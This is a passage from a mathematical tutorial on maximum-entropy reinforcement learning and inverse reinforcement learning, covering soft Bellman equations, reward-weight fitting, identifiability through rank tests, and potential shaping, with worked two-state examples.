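Subtract V_pi(s) = (T_pi V_pi)(s). The immediate rewards and entropies cancel, which leaves

V_soft(s) − V_pi(s) = lambda × KL(pi(·|s), pi_soft(·|s)) + gamma × (expected difference at the next state under pi).

The difference at the next state has the same form, so substituting repeatedly turns the right-hand side into a discounted sum of relative entropies along the path that pi takes. Averaging over the start distribution gives the gap identity,

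J(pi_soft) − J(pi) = lambda × (sum over s of mu(s) × KL(pi(·|s), pi_soft(·|s))),

where J is the whole objective and mu(s) is the discounted number of visits to s under pi. This is the formula for the loss that appeared earlier without a proof. Since the right-hand side is never negative, no policy beats pi_soft.

In the two-state example, the policy that chooses evenly scores 2.485, which is 0.288 below the optimum. Its relative entropy from the soft-optimal policy is

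1/2 × log((1/2)/(3/4)) + 1/2 × log((1/2)/(1/4)) = 0.144

in each state, and over two discounted visits this also comes to 0.288. The order of the two policies matters. Putting the soft-optimal policy first would give 0.262. The visits, too, must be those of the policy under evaluation.

Mu and colleagues give this proof in a few lines. They also apply the identity to a language model trained to click through small web tasks, with a penalty for departing from a reference model instead of the entropy bonus. When they reversed the order of the fields in the model's observations, the optimal policy stayed the same, but the model's success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. Its regularised return fell from 0.423 to −0.046, while the loss computed from relative entropies rose from 0.015 to 0.484. The return and the loss add up to 0.438 in both cases, as the identity requires when the best possible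 return is unchanged.

For bonuses other than entropy, the Bregman divergence replaces relative entropy. It is the amount by which the penalty at one distribution lies above its tangent at another. O'Donoghue (2022), in *On the connection between Bregman divergence and value*, proves that the identity still holds when the optimal policy gives every action a positive probability. Otherwise, the sum of divergences is only a lower bound on the loss.

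The equality can fail under the Tsallis bonus. In the two-state example, the optimal policy under that bonus is "always x", which scores 2.197. The even split scores 1.599, a loss of 0.599. The Bregman divergence accounts for only 0.5 of this loss, 1/4 per state over two visits. The other 0.099 arises because the advantage of x, log 3, is 0.099 above the threshold at which the agent stops using y. Each choice of y therefore loses an extra 0.099, and the even split makes one such choice in total, after discounting.

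*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) connects the loss to the concavity proof by expressing the loss as a Bregman divergence between the two occupancy measures, generated by the regulariser as a function of occupancy measure. This divergence is positive whenever the measures differ because the objective is strictly concave, so both proofs of uniqueness depend on strict concavity.

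### States that the process never visits

The gap identity implies that a policy with zero gap from a given start distribution must match pi_soft in every reachable state. Like the concavity proof, it does not constrain the policy in unreachable states.

The fixed point also determines the policy in the remaining states, because T updates every state, whether or not the process visits it. Suppose the two-state example has a third state, Z, with the same two actions and a reward of 0, which cannot be reached from X or Y. When the process starts in Y, the agent's behaviour in Z has no effect on its score. Under V_soft, x is still worth 2.485 and y 1.386 in Z, so pi_soft takes x there with probability 3/4. An agent that began in Z and did anything else there would lose at least lambda times the relative entropy of its policy with respect to pi_soft in that state. So a policy that is optimal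 from every state must equal pi_soft everywhere.

The fixed-point argument needs the reward, however, so it does not replace the concavity proof when someone knows only the feature expectations.

### Checking a candidate solution

At the fixed point, the softmax formula rearranges to

V(s) = r(s, a) + gamma × (sum over s' of P(s'|s, a) V(s')) − lambda log pi(a|s)

for every state and every action. Nachum and colleagues prove the converse: if some V and pi satisfy this equation everywhere, they must be V_soft and pi_soft. This provides a quick test of an answer from any source. In state Y of the two-state example, action x gives 2.485 − log(3/4) and action y gives 1.386 − log(1/4), and both equal 2.773. Solved for r, with the policy fixed, the same equation gives the rewards that explain that policy.

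When transitions are deterministic, the equation also adds up along any path. From s_0 to s_n,

V(s_0) − gamma^n × V(s_n) = sum from t = 0 to n − 1 of gamma^t × (r(s_t, a_t) − lambda log pi(a_t|s_t)).

The path may include actions that the agent seldom takes. In the example, for the path that takes y in Y and then x, the left side is 2.773 − 4.970/4 and the right side is −log(1/4) − 1/2 × log(3/4). Both equal 1.530. Ordinary optimal values do not have this property, because the rewards after a suboptimal action do not add up to the optimal value.

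Nachum and colleagues train neural networks by minimising the squared difference between the two sides of the path equation on recorded paths, including paths from another policy. When transitions are random, the equation holds only after averaging over next states, so squaring the difference on single sampled paths gives a biased estimate of the error.

### Finite horizons

If the process ends after a fixed number of steps, Gleave and Toyer start from the last step, where only the immediate reward counts, and apply the update backwards once for each earlier step. There is no fixed point to find in this case. Each step has its own softmax, so the policy is unique but can change with the time left.

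Starting the iteration from zero performs this calculation. In the two-state example, the values after n updates are the optimal values with n steps to go. With one step left, the agent's action cannot affect its reward, so it chooses each action with equal probability. With two or more steps left, it takes x with probability 3/4.

Backward calculation also works without a discount. With gamma = 1, the agent in the example still chooses evenly at the last step, but takes x with probability 9/10 at every earlier step. Each extra step adds log 10, or 2.303, to both values, so they are finite for every finite horizon but grow without limit as the horizon lengthens.

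The same applies if a process can never return to a state it has left, even when it has no clock. *Network-based Representations and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models for Multiple Discrete Choice Analysis* (2023) models the choice of several items as a path through an acyclic network whose nodes form m + 2 tiers. Value iteration on this network is exact after m + 2 updates from any starting values, because each update makes the values of one more tier exact.

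### No discount and no fixed horizon

Without a discount, T is no longer a contraction, and the fixed-point equation can have no solution or infinitely many. The simplest case has one state and two actions that both return to it with reward r. At temperature 1 the equation is

V = V + r + log 2.

Without discounting, no value satisfies the soft Bellman equation unless r = −log 2. In that case every value does, because the reward for each step exactly cancels its entropy bonus. The softmax policy gives each action probability 1/2 whatever r is, since the two actions are identical. With a discount factor gamma below 1, the value is (r + log 2)/(1 − gamma).

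Now add a third action with reward 0 that ends the process. The equation becomes

exp(V) = 2 × exp(r) × exp(V) + 1,

and its solution is V = −log(1 − 2 exp(r)), provided that r is below −log 2, or about −0.693. At r = −1 the value is 1.331 and the agent leaves with probability 0.264 at each step. At r = −0.5 there is no finite value. Each loop costs 0.5, but the choice between two looping actions earns up to 0.693 in entropy, so the agent gains by staying longer and longer. Making every reward negative is thus not enough to guarantee a solution.

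This matters in transport research, where the recursive logit model describes a traveller choosing one road link after another until the destination. A road network with cycles has infinitely many possible paths, but the log-sum-exp recursion removes the need to list them, as *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) explains. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) works through a small network with cycles in which the values are still finite and the traveller has a probability of only 0.0009 of going round a cycle two or more times.

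When transitions are deterministic and lambda is 1, setting z(s) = exp(V(s)) turns the fixed-point equation into a linear system, z = Mz + b. The entry of M for nodes s and s' is the sum of exp(r) over the links from s to s', and b contains the same sums for links that lead straight to the destination. If every node can reach the destination, a finite solution exists exactly when the spectral radius of M is below 1. The spectral radius is the long-run factor by which a vector grows with each multiplication by M, and in the one-state case it is 2 exp(r).

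According to *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models* (2022), whether the values exist depends on the network, the size of the utilities and the parameters being estimated. The paper cites Oyama and Hato as showing that the values may not exist even if all attributes in the utility are negative. This is a particular problem when fitting a reward, because the search may reach weights for which the model has no solution even though the best-fitting weights have one. A discount factor below 1 avoids the problem, but route-choice studies generally don't use one.

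### Average reward

With long-run average reward, values can only be relative. The usual equation, which Neu and colleagues use, contains an unknown constant g, the best attainable average of reward plus entropy bonus per step:

g + V(s) = lambda × log(sum over a of exp((r(s, a) + sum over s' of P(s'|s, a) V(s'))/lambda)).

Adding the same number to every V(s) leaves the equation true, so its solution for V is never unique. The policy does not change, because the softmax depends only on differences between its inputs.

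*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* restores a contraction with a minorisation condition. It assumes that each state s' has a number xi(s') such that, from any state and under any action, the process moves to s' with probability at least xi(s'). The sum of these numbers must lie strictly between 0 and 1. Subtracting xi(s') from every probability of moving to s' leaves weights that sum to kappa = 1 − (sum over s' of xi(s')). By the argument given above for gamma, the soft Bellman operator with these weights is a contraction with factor kappa. The subtraction lowers every action value by the same amount, the sum over s' of xi(s') V(s'), so it does not change the policy. This amount equals g.

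Suppose each action in the two-state example fails one time in ten and leads to the other state instead. Then xi is 0.1 for both states and kappa is 0.8. After the subtraction, x leads to X and y leads to Y, each with weight 0.8, so the equation is the original discounted one with 0.8 in place of gamma. Its solution has V(X) = 11.782 and V(Y) = 9.584, so the agent takes x with probability 0.853 and earns 0.1 × (11.782 + 9.584), or 2.137, per step.

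The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the original example, action x never leads to Y and action y never leads to X, so xi must be zero in both states and the condition fails. The average-reward equation still has a solution, in which g = log 10 and x has probability 9/10.

### A similar operator with several fixed points

If an agent chooses actions by softmax but receives no reward for entropy, the value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by their softmax probabilities. Asadi and Littman call this average the Boltzmann operator. It equals the log-sum-exp minus lambda times the entropy of the softmax, and because of the subtracted term, the convergence proof no longer applies.

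The average is not monotone. At temperature 1, two actions worth 5 and 0 have a weighted average of 4.967. Raising the second from 0 to 1 lowers the average to 4.928, because the agent takes the worse action more often. The average can also change by more than the action values do. Raising the first action from 5 to 6, with the second at 1, increases it by 1.038. With two actions, the operator can stretch the largest difference between two sets of action values by a factor of up to about 1.2, at any temperature. The discounted operator is therefore a contraction if gamma is below about 0.83, but not always above that.

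Asadi and Littman give an example with two states, two actions and gamma = 0.98, in which value iteration with the Boltzmann operator has two fixed points over a range of temperatures. They also ran SARSA, an algorithm that learns action values from sampled experience, at a temperature of about 0.06, and its estimates kept moving between the two fixed points. For an agent that uses the Boltzmann operator, a single reward can therefore be consistent with more than one policy.

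Asadi and Littman propose a replacement called mellowmax, which is the log-sum-exp with an average of the exponentials instead of a sum. Compared with the ordinary log-sum-exp, it lowers the value of a state with k actions by lambda log k at each update. If every state has the same number of actions, all values fall by the same constant, and the softmax of the action values at the original temperature is unchanged. If the numbers differ, mellowmax removes the advantage that log-sum-exp gives to states with more actions. Asadi and Littman also adjust the temperature in each state so that the policy's average action value equals the mellowmax, so their policy is generally not soft-optimal.

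The Boltzmann operator can be useful for learning even though it is not a contraction. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018), which credits Littman (1996) with a counterexample to contraction, reports that deep Q-networks get better test scores when this operator replaces the maximum in their learning targets. But better scores do not guarantee a unique policy, which inverse reinforcement learning needs to get one definite prediction from each candidate reward.

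## Fitting reward weights and checking whether they are unique

Soft value iteration computes a policy from a reward, and fitting reverses this by searching for reward weights theta whose soft-optimal policy has the same feature expectations as the expert. The concavity proof shows that this policy is unique on the states it visits, but several weight vectors may produce it, and sometimes no finite weight vector does.

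### From multipliers to reward weights

Write f(pi) for the feature expectations of a policy pi, f_E for the expert's, and H(pi) for causal entropy. The feature-matching problem is to maximise H(pi) subject to f(pi) = f_E. Its Lagrangian replaces the constraint with a price theta on each unit of mismatch:

L(pi, theta) = H(pi) + theta · (f(pi) − f_E).

For a fixed theta, the term theta · f_E does not depend on the policy. The rest of L is the causal entropy plus the expected return under the reward theta · phi(s, a). The policy that maximises L is therefore pi_theta, the soft-optimal policy for that reward at temperature 1, and the multipliers theta act as reward weights. If the demonstrator's temperature is lambda, the weights are lambda times the multipliers, so demonstrations can determine only the ratio of the weights to the temperature.

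The dual function is the maximum of L over policies,

G(theta) = V_0(theta) − theta · f_E,

where V_0(theta) is the soft-optimal value averaged over the start distribution. Fitting the weights means minimising G.

### The gradient and the algorithm

To find the gradient, differentiate the soft Bellman equations with respect to theta. The derivative of V(s) is the average of the derivatives of Q(s, a), weighted by the softmax probabilities. The derivative of Q(s, a) is phi(s, a) plus gamma times the expected derivative of V at the next state. Substituting one into the other repeatedly, as Gleave and Toyer do for a finite horizon, shows that the derivative of V(s) is the feature expectation of pi_theta from s onwards. Hence

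gradient of G = f(pi_theta) − f_E.

If the gradient is zero, pi_theta matches the expert's features. Any other policy that matches them earns the same return under theta. Since pi_theta maximizes the sum of return and entropy, no such policy can have more entropy, so pi_theta solves the feature-matching problem. This argument fills a gap in Gleave and Toyer's derivation, which applies the standard method for convex problems to a non-convex one.

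The algorithm is:

1. Average the discounted feature totals of the demonstrations to estimate f_E, and start with any theta, for example zero.
2. Run soft value iteration for the reward theta · phi to get pi_theta.
3. Solve the flow equations for the occupancy measure of pi_theta and compute f(pi_theta).
4. Subtract a step size times f(pi_theta) − f_E from theta.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the mismatch is small enough.

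Take the two-state example with the single feature "in X", for which f_E = 3/4. The start value is 2 log(1 + exp(theta/2)), so

G(theta) = 2 log(1 + exp(theta/2)) − 3/4 × theta.

The model's feature expectation equals its probability of taking x, which is exp(theta/2)/(1 + exp(theta/2)). This is 3/4 when theta = 2 log 3, the reward that generated the behaviour. With a step size of 8, the algorithm gets close within three steps:

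| Steps | theta | Model's feature expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2.000 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 2.152 | 0.746 |
| 3 | 2.186 | 0.749 |
| Limit | 2.197 | 0.750 |

### Convexity and flat directions

For each fixed policy, L is a linear function of theta plus a constant. At each theta, G equals the largest value among these functions, so G is convex. Gradient steps of a suitable size therefore cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not global.

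G need not be strictly convex. If G is linear between two weight vectors, the policy that is optimal at the midpoint is also optimal at both ends, because its linear L touches G at the midpoint and never exceeds it, so L and G must agree along the whole segment. Conversely, if two weight vectors have the same soft-optimal behaviour, G has the same gradient at both and is linear between them. The fitted weights can therefore fail to be unique only if there is a flat direction, meaning a change of weights that leaves the policy unchanged.

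The second derivatives of G show where the flat directions are. Let A_i(s, a) be the advantage of action a for feature i, meaning the expected discounted total of that feature after taking a in s, minus its average over the actions of pi_theta in s. The entry of the curvature matrix for features i and j is

C_ij = sum over s and a of mu(s, a) × A_i(s, a) × A_j(s, a),

where mu is the occupancy measure of pi_theta. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this formula for a finite horizon without discounting. In the discounted version, mu supplies the factors gamma^t.

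In the two-state example, taking x instead of y adds 1/2 to the discounted time in X. At theta = 2 log 3, the advantages are 1/8 for x and −3/8 for y. Summing their mean square over two visits gives a curvature of 0.094, which is positive, so the weight is unique.

Now add the feature "in Y", with weight theta_Y, and call the first weight theta_X. The expert's feature expectations are 3/4 and 5/4, and the dual becomes

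G = 2 log(1 + exp((theta_X − theta_Y)/2)) − 3/4 × (theta_X − theta_Y).

Only the difference between the weights appears, so the data determine only that difference, which is 2 log 3. The curvature matrix has 0.094 on the diagonal and −0.094 off it, and multiplying it by the vector (1, 1) gives zero. Gradient steps from (0, 0) end at (1.099, −1.099), while steps from (5, 5) end at (6.099, 3.901), which fits equally well.

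### A test that needs no data

A direction v is flat when v · phi, treated as a reward, has the same expected discounted total from each reachable state whatever the agent does. Call this total W(s). It must satisfy

v · phi(s, a) + gamma × (sum over s' of P(s'|s, a) W(s')) = W(s)

for every action in every reachable state. Adding v · phi to the reward then raises every action value in state s by W(s), and the softmax does not change. The same equation applies to rewards that are not tied to features.

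Theta does not appear in this equation, so the flat directions are the same at every theta. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the corresponding result for finite horizons. One can therefore check for uniqueness before collecting any demonstrations, by building a matrix with a row for each reachable state and action. It has one column for each feature and one for each reachable state. The column for state s' contains 1 in the rows that belong to s' and 0 elsewhere, minus gamma × P(s'|s, a). The number of flat directions is the number of columns minus the rank. For the two-state example, with a third feature that counts each use of action x, the matrix is:

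| State, action | In X | In Y | Took x | State X | State Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| X, y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1/2 |
| Y, x | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1/2 | 1 |
| Y, y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

With "in X" alone, the three relevant columns have rank 3 and the weight is unique. With "in X" and "in Y", the four columns have rank 3, leaving one flat direction. The pair "in X" and "took x" also has one flat direction, but it is harder to spot because neither feature is a multiple of the other and they do not add up to a constant. Taking x always puts the agent in X one step later, so a reward of 1 for being in X and −1/2 for taking x always totals 1 starting from X and 0 starting from Y. This is why a reward of 2 log 3 for being in X and a reward of log 3 for taking x gave the same policy in the first section. A check for correlated features would miss this flat direction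 because such a check ignores the transition law.

With n reachable states and k actions, the test's matrix has n × k rows, so at most n × (k − 1) features can all have unique weights.

The curvature matrix gives the same answer in exact arithmetic, but in numerical work a small curvature can be mistaken for zero when the policy is nearly deterministic. In the one-feature example, the curvature falls from 0.125 at theta = 0, where the policy chooses evenly, to only 0.003 at theta = 10, although the weight is still unique. Since the flat directions do not depend on theta, it is safer to look for them at theta = 0.

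### When no finite weights exist

If the expert always takes x, f_E is 1 and the one-feature dual is 2 log(1 + exp(−theta/2)), which approaches zero as theta grows but never reaches it. The feature-matching policy is unique, but no finite weight produces it, because a soft-optimal policy always gives y some probability. The weight the program returns therefore depends on its stopping rule. It is about 9.2 if the program stops once the mismatch is down to 0.01, and about 13.8 if the tolerance is 0.001.

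Finite weights exist exactly when some policy matches the features and gives every action positive probability in every reachable state. If finite weights exist, their soft-optimal policy is such a policy. Conversely, suppose such a policy exists. As theta moves far in a direction v, the slope of G approaches the highest possible return under the reward v · phi minus the matching policy's return. A policy that uses every action can achieve the highest return only if all actions are equally good in every reachable state, which makes v a flat direction. G therefore eventually rises in every direction that is not flat, so it has a minimum.

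The fitted weight can be finite and unique even if the expert doesn't use every action. One of the alternative policies in the first section takes x with probability 3/5 in Y and never leaves X, and it has a feature expectation of 3/4. If the expert follows this policy, fitting gives the same weight as before, 2 log 3, but the fitted policy differs from the expert's in both states. So a unique weight is not evidence that the model describes the expert.

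Sometimes no policy can match the sample averages. In the version of the two-state example where each action fails one time in ten, the expected discounted time in X is at most 0.9 under any policy. If the expert always takes x, 35% of recorded ten-move runs contain no failure, and each of those runs has a discounted total of 0.999 for "in X". If theta is fitted to one such run alone, the gradient of G is at most −0.099 at every theta, so the fit sends theta to infinity while G falls without limit.

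The same can happen when the demonstrations come from a different environment. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) study a learner who must match the expert's state visits under a different transition law. They write the flow equations as a linear system for the learner's action probabilities and claim that a matching policy exists if and only if the system passes a rank test. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, because the test does not require the probabilities to be non-negative. Suppose the expert always takes x in an environment where actions never fail, which gives one discounted visit to each state, while the learner's actions fail one time in ten. The linear system then has solutions, but in all of them the learner's probabilities of taking x in the two states add up to 2.25, so none is a policy.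 The right check is a linear program that includes the non-negativity conditions. The matrix in the paper also lacks a factor of gamma, and without it even achievable targets fail the test.

### Relaxed constraints and penalties

One remedy is to allow a small margin, epsilon, around each target, as Ziebart and colleagues suggest. The Lagrangian then has one multiplier for each upper limit and one for each lower limit, which adds a penalty to G equal to epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights. Finite weights exist if the margins are wide enough for a policy that uses every action to stay strictly inside them, but these weights need not be unique. In the example with "in X" and "in Y", the penalty is the same for every split of a given difference into a non-negative weight on X and a non-positive weight on Y.

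Another remedy is to drop the constraint and subtract the squared mismatch, divided by 2c, from the entropy. The dual is then G plus c/2 times the sum of the squared weights. This function is strictly convex, and its squared term eventually grows faster than G can fall, so it always has exactly one minimum.

However, the uniqueness comes from the penalty. For the expert who always takes x, the fitted weight is 5.64 with c = 0.01 and 9.33 with c = 0.001. With both features, "in X" and "in Y", and a very small c, the original expert's fitted weights are 1.099 and −1.099, which have the smallest sum of squares of any pair that fits. If the second feature's units change so that it is recorded as 10 per visit instead of 1, the same rule gives a reward of 0.022 for X and −2.175 for Y, even though the behaviour and the evidence are the same.

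The penalty also shifts weights that the data do determine. With "in X" alone and c = 0.01, the minimum is at 1.99 instead of 2.197. Someone with prior knowledge about the weights may want this. Otherwise, it is better to report the flat directions along with the fitted weights, so that nobody mistakes an effect of the penalty for a finding about the expert.

### When the dual is a likelihood

Maximum likelihood looks for the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. For a complete recorded path, the path equation of the previous section becomes, once transitions may be random,

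−(sum of gamma^t log pi_theta(a_t|s_t)) = V(s_0) − theta · (feature totals of the path) + (sum of gamma^(t+1) × e_t),

where e_t = V(s_{t+1}) − (sum over s' of P(s'|s_t, a_t) V(s')) is the value of the actual next state minus the value expected before the move. The left side is the negative log of the discounted likelihood. The first two terms on the right are the path's contribution to G, provided that the starting state is fixed.

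The e_t average to zero under the true transition law, whatever the expert's policy. With unlimited data from the same environment, minimising G is therefore equivalent to maximising the discounted likelihood. If transitions are deterministic, every e_t is zero and the equivalence holds on any sample. Gleave and Toyer warn that it is only approximate with finitely many demonstrations in a random environment. In *Exact Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control for Modeling Human Attention Switching*, Schmitt, Bieg and colleagues (2016) note that the two gradients coincide if the observed transition frequencies equal the transition law.

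When the frequencies differ, the likelihood can be non-concave. V is convex in theta, but e_t is a convex function minus an average of convex functions, so it can curve upward or downward.

Consider an agent that can stop, for nothing, or gamble. Half the time the gamble ends the process, and otherwise it offers a prize that the agent can take or leave. There is no discount, and the only feature is 1 for taking the prize. Reaching the prize is worth log(1 + exp(theta)), so gambling is worth half of that. Suppose the only demonstration is a gamble that ended the process. Its negative log-likelihood is

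log(1 + 1/sqrt(1 + exp(theta))),

which falls from 0.693 to 0 as theta goes from minus infinity to infinity. A convex function that falls somewhere must rise without limit to the left, so this one is not convex. The dual for the same demonstration is log(1 + sqrt(1 + exp(theta))), which is convex and increasing. So the likelihood pushes theta up, because the agent chose to gamble for the prize, while the dual pushes it down, because the agent never took one.

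The disagreement can persist in larger samples. Suppose ten demonstrations consist of four stops, four gambles that end the process, and two gambles that reach the prize, which the agent takes once and leaves once. Minimising the dual gives theta = −0.58, while maximising the likelihood gives 0.06. On average, three of the six gambles would reach the prize, but only two did. Maximising the likelihood attributes this shortfall to chance, while minimising the dual lowers theta to account for it.

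Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the sampled likelihood is in general not concave under random transitions, and say it is unclear whether it can be maximised efficiently. Schmitt and colleagues compared the two methods on models of drivers dividing their attention between steering and a second task. The results were similar on a large set of simulated data but differed significantly on small sets and on real data. They point out that the likelihood has the advantage that it can estimate the transition law at the same time.

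Discounting also matters, because the dual gives later choices less weight, whereas an ordinary likelihood weights every recorded choice equally. If the model is correct, both lead to the same policy in the limit of unlimited data, but if it is wrong, their results can differ widely. The expert who takes x with probability 3/5 in Y and never leaves X takes y an average of 0.67 times in runs of 100 choices. The ordinary likelihood then gives a reward weight of about 10, compared with 2.197 from the dual.

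### A faulty proof of convexity

In an appendix, Viano and colleagues minimise the expected value of −log pi_theta along paths of a feature-matching policy. To show that this objective is convex in theta, they write log pi_theta(a|s) as Q(s, a) − V(s), observe that Q and V are both convex, and conclude that log pi_theta is convex.

This does not follow, because a difference of convex functions need not be convex. In the one-feature example, the log probability of taking x is −log(1 + exp(−theta/2)), which is concave. Even if log pi_theta were convex, that would not help, because the cost contains −log pi_theta and would then be concave. The gambling example shows that −log pi_theta is not always convex either.

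The cost itself is still convex. Because the paths follow the learner's own transition law, the e_t average to zero and the cost reduces to V_0(theta) minus a linear function. Viano and colleagues use this cancellation to derive the gradient, but not to prove convexity.

They also say that the weights are not unique because log-sum-exp is not strictly convex. The weights are indeed not unique in their main setting, which has one feature for each state, but this is because the features add up to 1 at every step. Log-sum-exp's lack of strict convexity is not enough to make the weights non-unique in general. When "in X" is the only feature, the soft Bellman equations contain the same log-sum-exp, but the weight is unique.

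### Neural-network rewards

When a neural network computes the reward r_theta(s, a), the reward is not linear in the network's weights. Gleave and Toyer show that the gradient keeps the same form, with the derivatives of r_theta replacing the features. It equals the model's expected discounted total of these derivatives minus the expert's. G is still convex as a function of the reward values, but not as a function of the weights.

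The simplest case is a reward of theta_1 × theta_2 for being in X, which is equivalent to a two-layer linear network. Every pair of weights with a product of 2 log 3 fits the original expert. The gradient is also zero at (0, 0), where the model's feature expectation is 1/2 and the expert's is 3/4. A zero gradient therefore no longer guarantees that the feature expectations match, and an algorithm that starts at (0, 0) stays there.

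The maximum-entropy justification also no longer applies, because there is no fixed list of features to match. Gleave and Toyer say that the method still appears to work well in practice. If the earlier layers of the network are trained first and then frozen, their outputs are fixed features, so the convexity result and the rank test apply again to the weights of the last layer.

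## Finding every reward that explains one policy

A fitting program returns one reward, and the rank test shows in how many independent directions that reward can change without changing the policy. When the reward can take any value for each state and action, solving the soft Bellman equation for the reward instead of the policy gives a single formula for all the rewards that fit.

### Solving the soft Bellman equation for the reward

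Take a policy pi that gives every action a positive probability in every state, and choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Cao and colleagues prove that there is exactly one reward for which pi is the soft-optimal policy and v(s) is the soft-optimal value of each state s:

f(s, a) = lambda log pi(a|s) + v(s) − gamma × (sum over s' of P(s'|s, a) v(s')).

No other reward is possible, because this is the equation used earlier to check a candidate solution, which any soft-optimal policy and its values must satisfy. To see that this reward works, apply the soft Bellman operator to v. The action values are

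Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + gamma × (sum over s' of P(s'|s, a) v(s')) = lambda log pi(a|s) + v(s).

Since the action probabilities sum to 1, the log-sum-exp of the action values at s is v(s). So v is a fixed point of the operator, and the operator has only one. The softmax of the action values is pi.

Cao and colleagues prove the fixed-point step without using the contraction. Let g(s) be the true soft-optimal value minus v(s), divided by lambda. Substituting the formula for f into the soft Bellman equation gives

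exp(g(s)) = sum over a of pi(a|s) × exp(gamma × (sum over s' of P(s'|s, a) g(s'))).

In the state where g is smallest, the right side is at least exp(gamma × min g). So min g ≥ gamma × min g, and min g cannot be negative. The same argument in the state where g is largest shows that max g cannot be positive, so g is zero everywhere. The published proof uses Jensen's inequality at both steps, but it is enough that an average lies between its smallest and largest terms.

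### One free number for each state

The earlier count left n numbers free in a problem with n states, and the theorem shows that these are the values v(s). Different choices of v give different rewards, because v is the value function of the reward it produces. One of the n freedoms is the familiar constant shift, because adding c to every v(s) adds (1 − gamma) × c to every reward.

In the two-state example, the observed policy takes x with probability 3/4 in both states. Here are four of the rewards that explain it at temperature 1:

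| v(X) | v(Y) | x in X | y in X | x in Y | y in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.288 | −1.386 | −0.288 | −1.386 |
| 2.773 | 2.773 | 1.099 | 0 | 1.099 | 0 |
| 4.970 | 2.773 | 2.197 | 2.197 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | −0.288 | −3.386 | 3.712 | 0.614 |

The top row is an action reward, log(3/4) for x and log(1/4) for y in either state. The second row is the action reward from the first section, log 3 for x and 0 for y, which differs from the top row only by a constant. Choosing v(X) = 2 log 12 and v(Y) = 2 log 4 turns the top row into the state reward in the third row, 2 log 3 in X and 0 in Y.

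Under the reward in the bottom row, the agent receives more in Y than in X whichever action it takes, and the value of starting in Y is 4 higher than that of starting in X. The agent still takes x three times in four, because this reward gives it a large amount for leaving Y and a penalty for going back. The policy therefore doesn't even determine which state the agent would rather be in.

Apart from a constant, every compatible reward in this example gives u for each step in X and log 3 − u/2 for each use of x, where u can be any number. The rows of the table have u = 0, 0, 2 log 3 and −4. Changing u moves the reward along the flat direction found earlier for the features "in X" and "took x".

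### Potential shaping

In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell studied how to give a learning agent extra rewards without changing which policies are optimal. Their method, potential shaping, assigns a number Phi(s) to each state, called its potential, and adds gamma × Phi(s') − Phi(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. Along any path, the discounted sum of these additions is

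−Phi(s_0) + gamma Phi(s_1) − gamma Phi(s_1) + gamma^2 Phi(s_2) − ... = −Phi(s_0).

Everything except the first term cancels, so all policies that start in the same state gain or lose the same amount. Shaping doesn't change their causal entropies, which depend only on the action probabilities and the transition law, so the soft-optimal policy stays the same. Kang (2026) proves this in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* by showing that shaping shifts all action values in a given state by the same amount.

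The formula for f shows that the converse is also true. Two compatible rewards with value functions v1 and v2 differ by shaping with the potential v1 − v2, averaged over next states. For instance, shaping with the potential −2 log 3 in X and 0 in Y turns a reward of log 3 for taking x into a reward of 2 log 3 for being in X.

The equation for flat directions can therefore also test whether two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy. Call their difference d(s, a), pick one action in each state, and solve

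w(s) − gamma × (sum over s' of P(s'|s, a) w(s')) = d(s, a)

for w, using only the chosen actions. There is exactly one solution, since gamma is below 1. The policies are the same if and only if w also satisfies the equation for all the other actions. For the state reward minus the action reward above, d is 2.197 for y in X and 0 for y in Y. Choosing y in both states gives w(Y) = 0 and w(X) = 2.197. The equation then predicts differences of 1.099 for x in X and −1.099 for x in Y, which are correct.

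The converse fails without an entropy bonus. Gleave and Toyer mention scale as well as shaping among the differences that never change the optimal policy, and doubling every reward does indeed leave an ordinary optimal policy optimal. At a fixed temperature it does not leave the soft-optimal policy unchanged, because

2 × return + lambda × entropy = 2 × (return + lambda/2 × entropy),

so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the temperature.

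With a finite horizon of T steps, the cancellation leaves an extra term, gamma^T × Phi(s_T), which can add more reward for some final states than for others. Shaping preserves the policy if the potential is zero in every final state. Cao and colleagues give the corresponding formula for rewards that may vary with time. In that formula, the function v has a separate value for each state at each time, except at the end, where it must equal the known final reward, so n × T values are free. Requiring the reward to be the same at every step can remove most of this freedom.

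### What the compatible rewards have in common

Compatible rewards can differ, but in the environment where the demonstrations took place, they all give the same difference in expected return between any two policies that start in the same state. Someone who only needs to compare policies there can therefore use any compatible reward.

The same holds for single paths when transitions are deterministic. By the path equation, if two paths have the same start, the same end and the same number of steps, the difference between their discounted rewards is lambda times the difference between their discounted log probabilities. In the two-state example, the path that goes from Y to X and stays there has a discounted reward log 3 higher than the path that waits one step in Y before going to X, under every reward in the table.

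A statement such as "X has a higher reward than Y" does not have this property. Neither does a comparison of the values of two starting states, since v is arbitrary.

### Earlier results in economics

Economists reached this characterisation through a different model of the demonstrator. In a dynamic discrete choice model, the agent always takes the best action after counting a bonus or penalty for each action, called a shock, that the observer cannot see. Suppose the shocks are independent across actions and steps and follow a Gumbel distribution (bell-shaped, with a longer right tail) with mean zero and scale lambda. The agent picks the action with the largest sum of action value and shock, so it picks each action with its softmax probability. The expected value of that largest sum is the log-sum-exp of the action values, so the values satisfy the soft Bellman equation.

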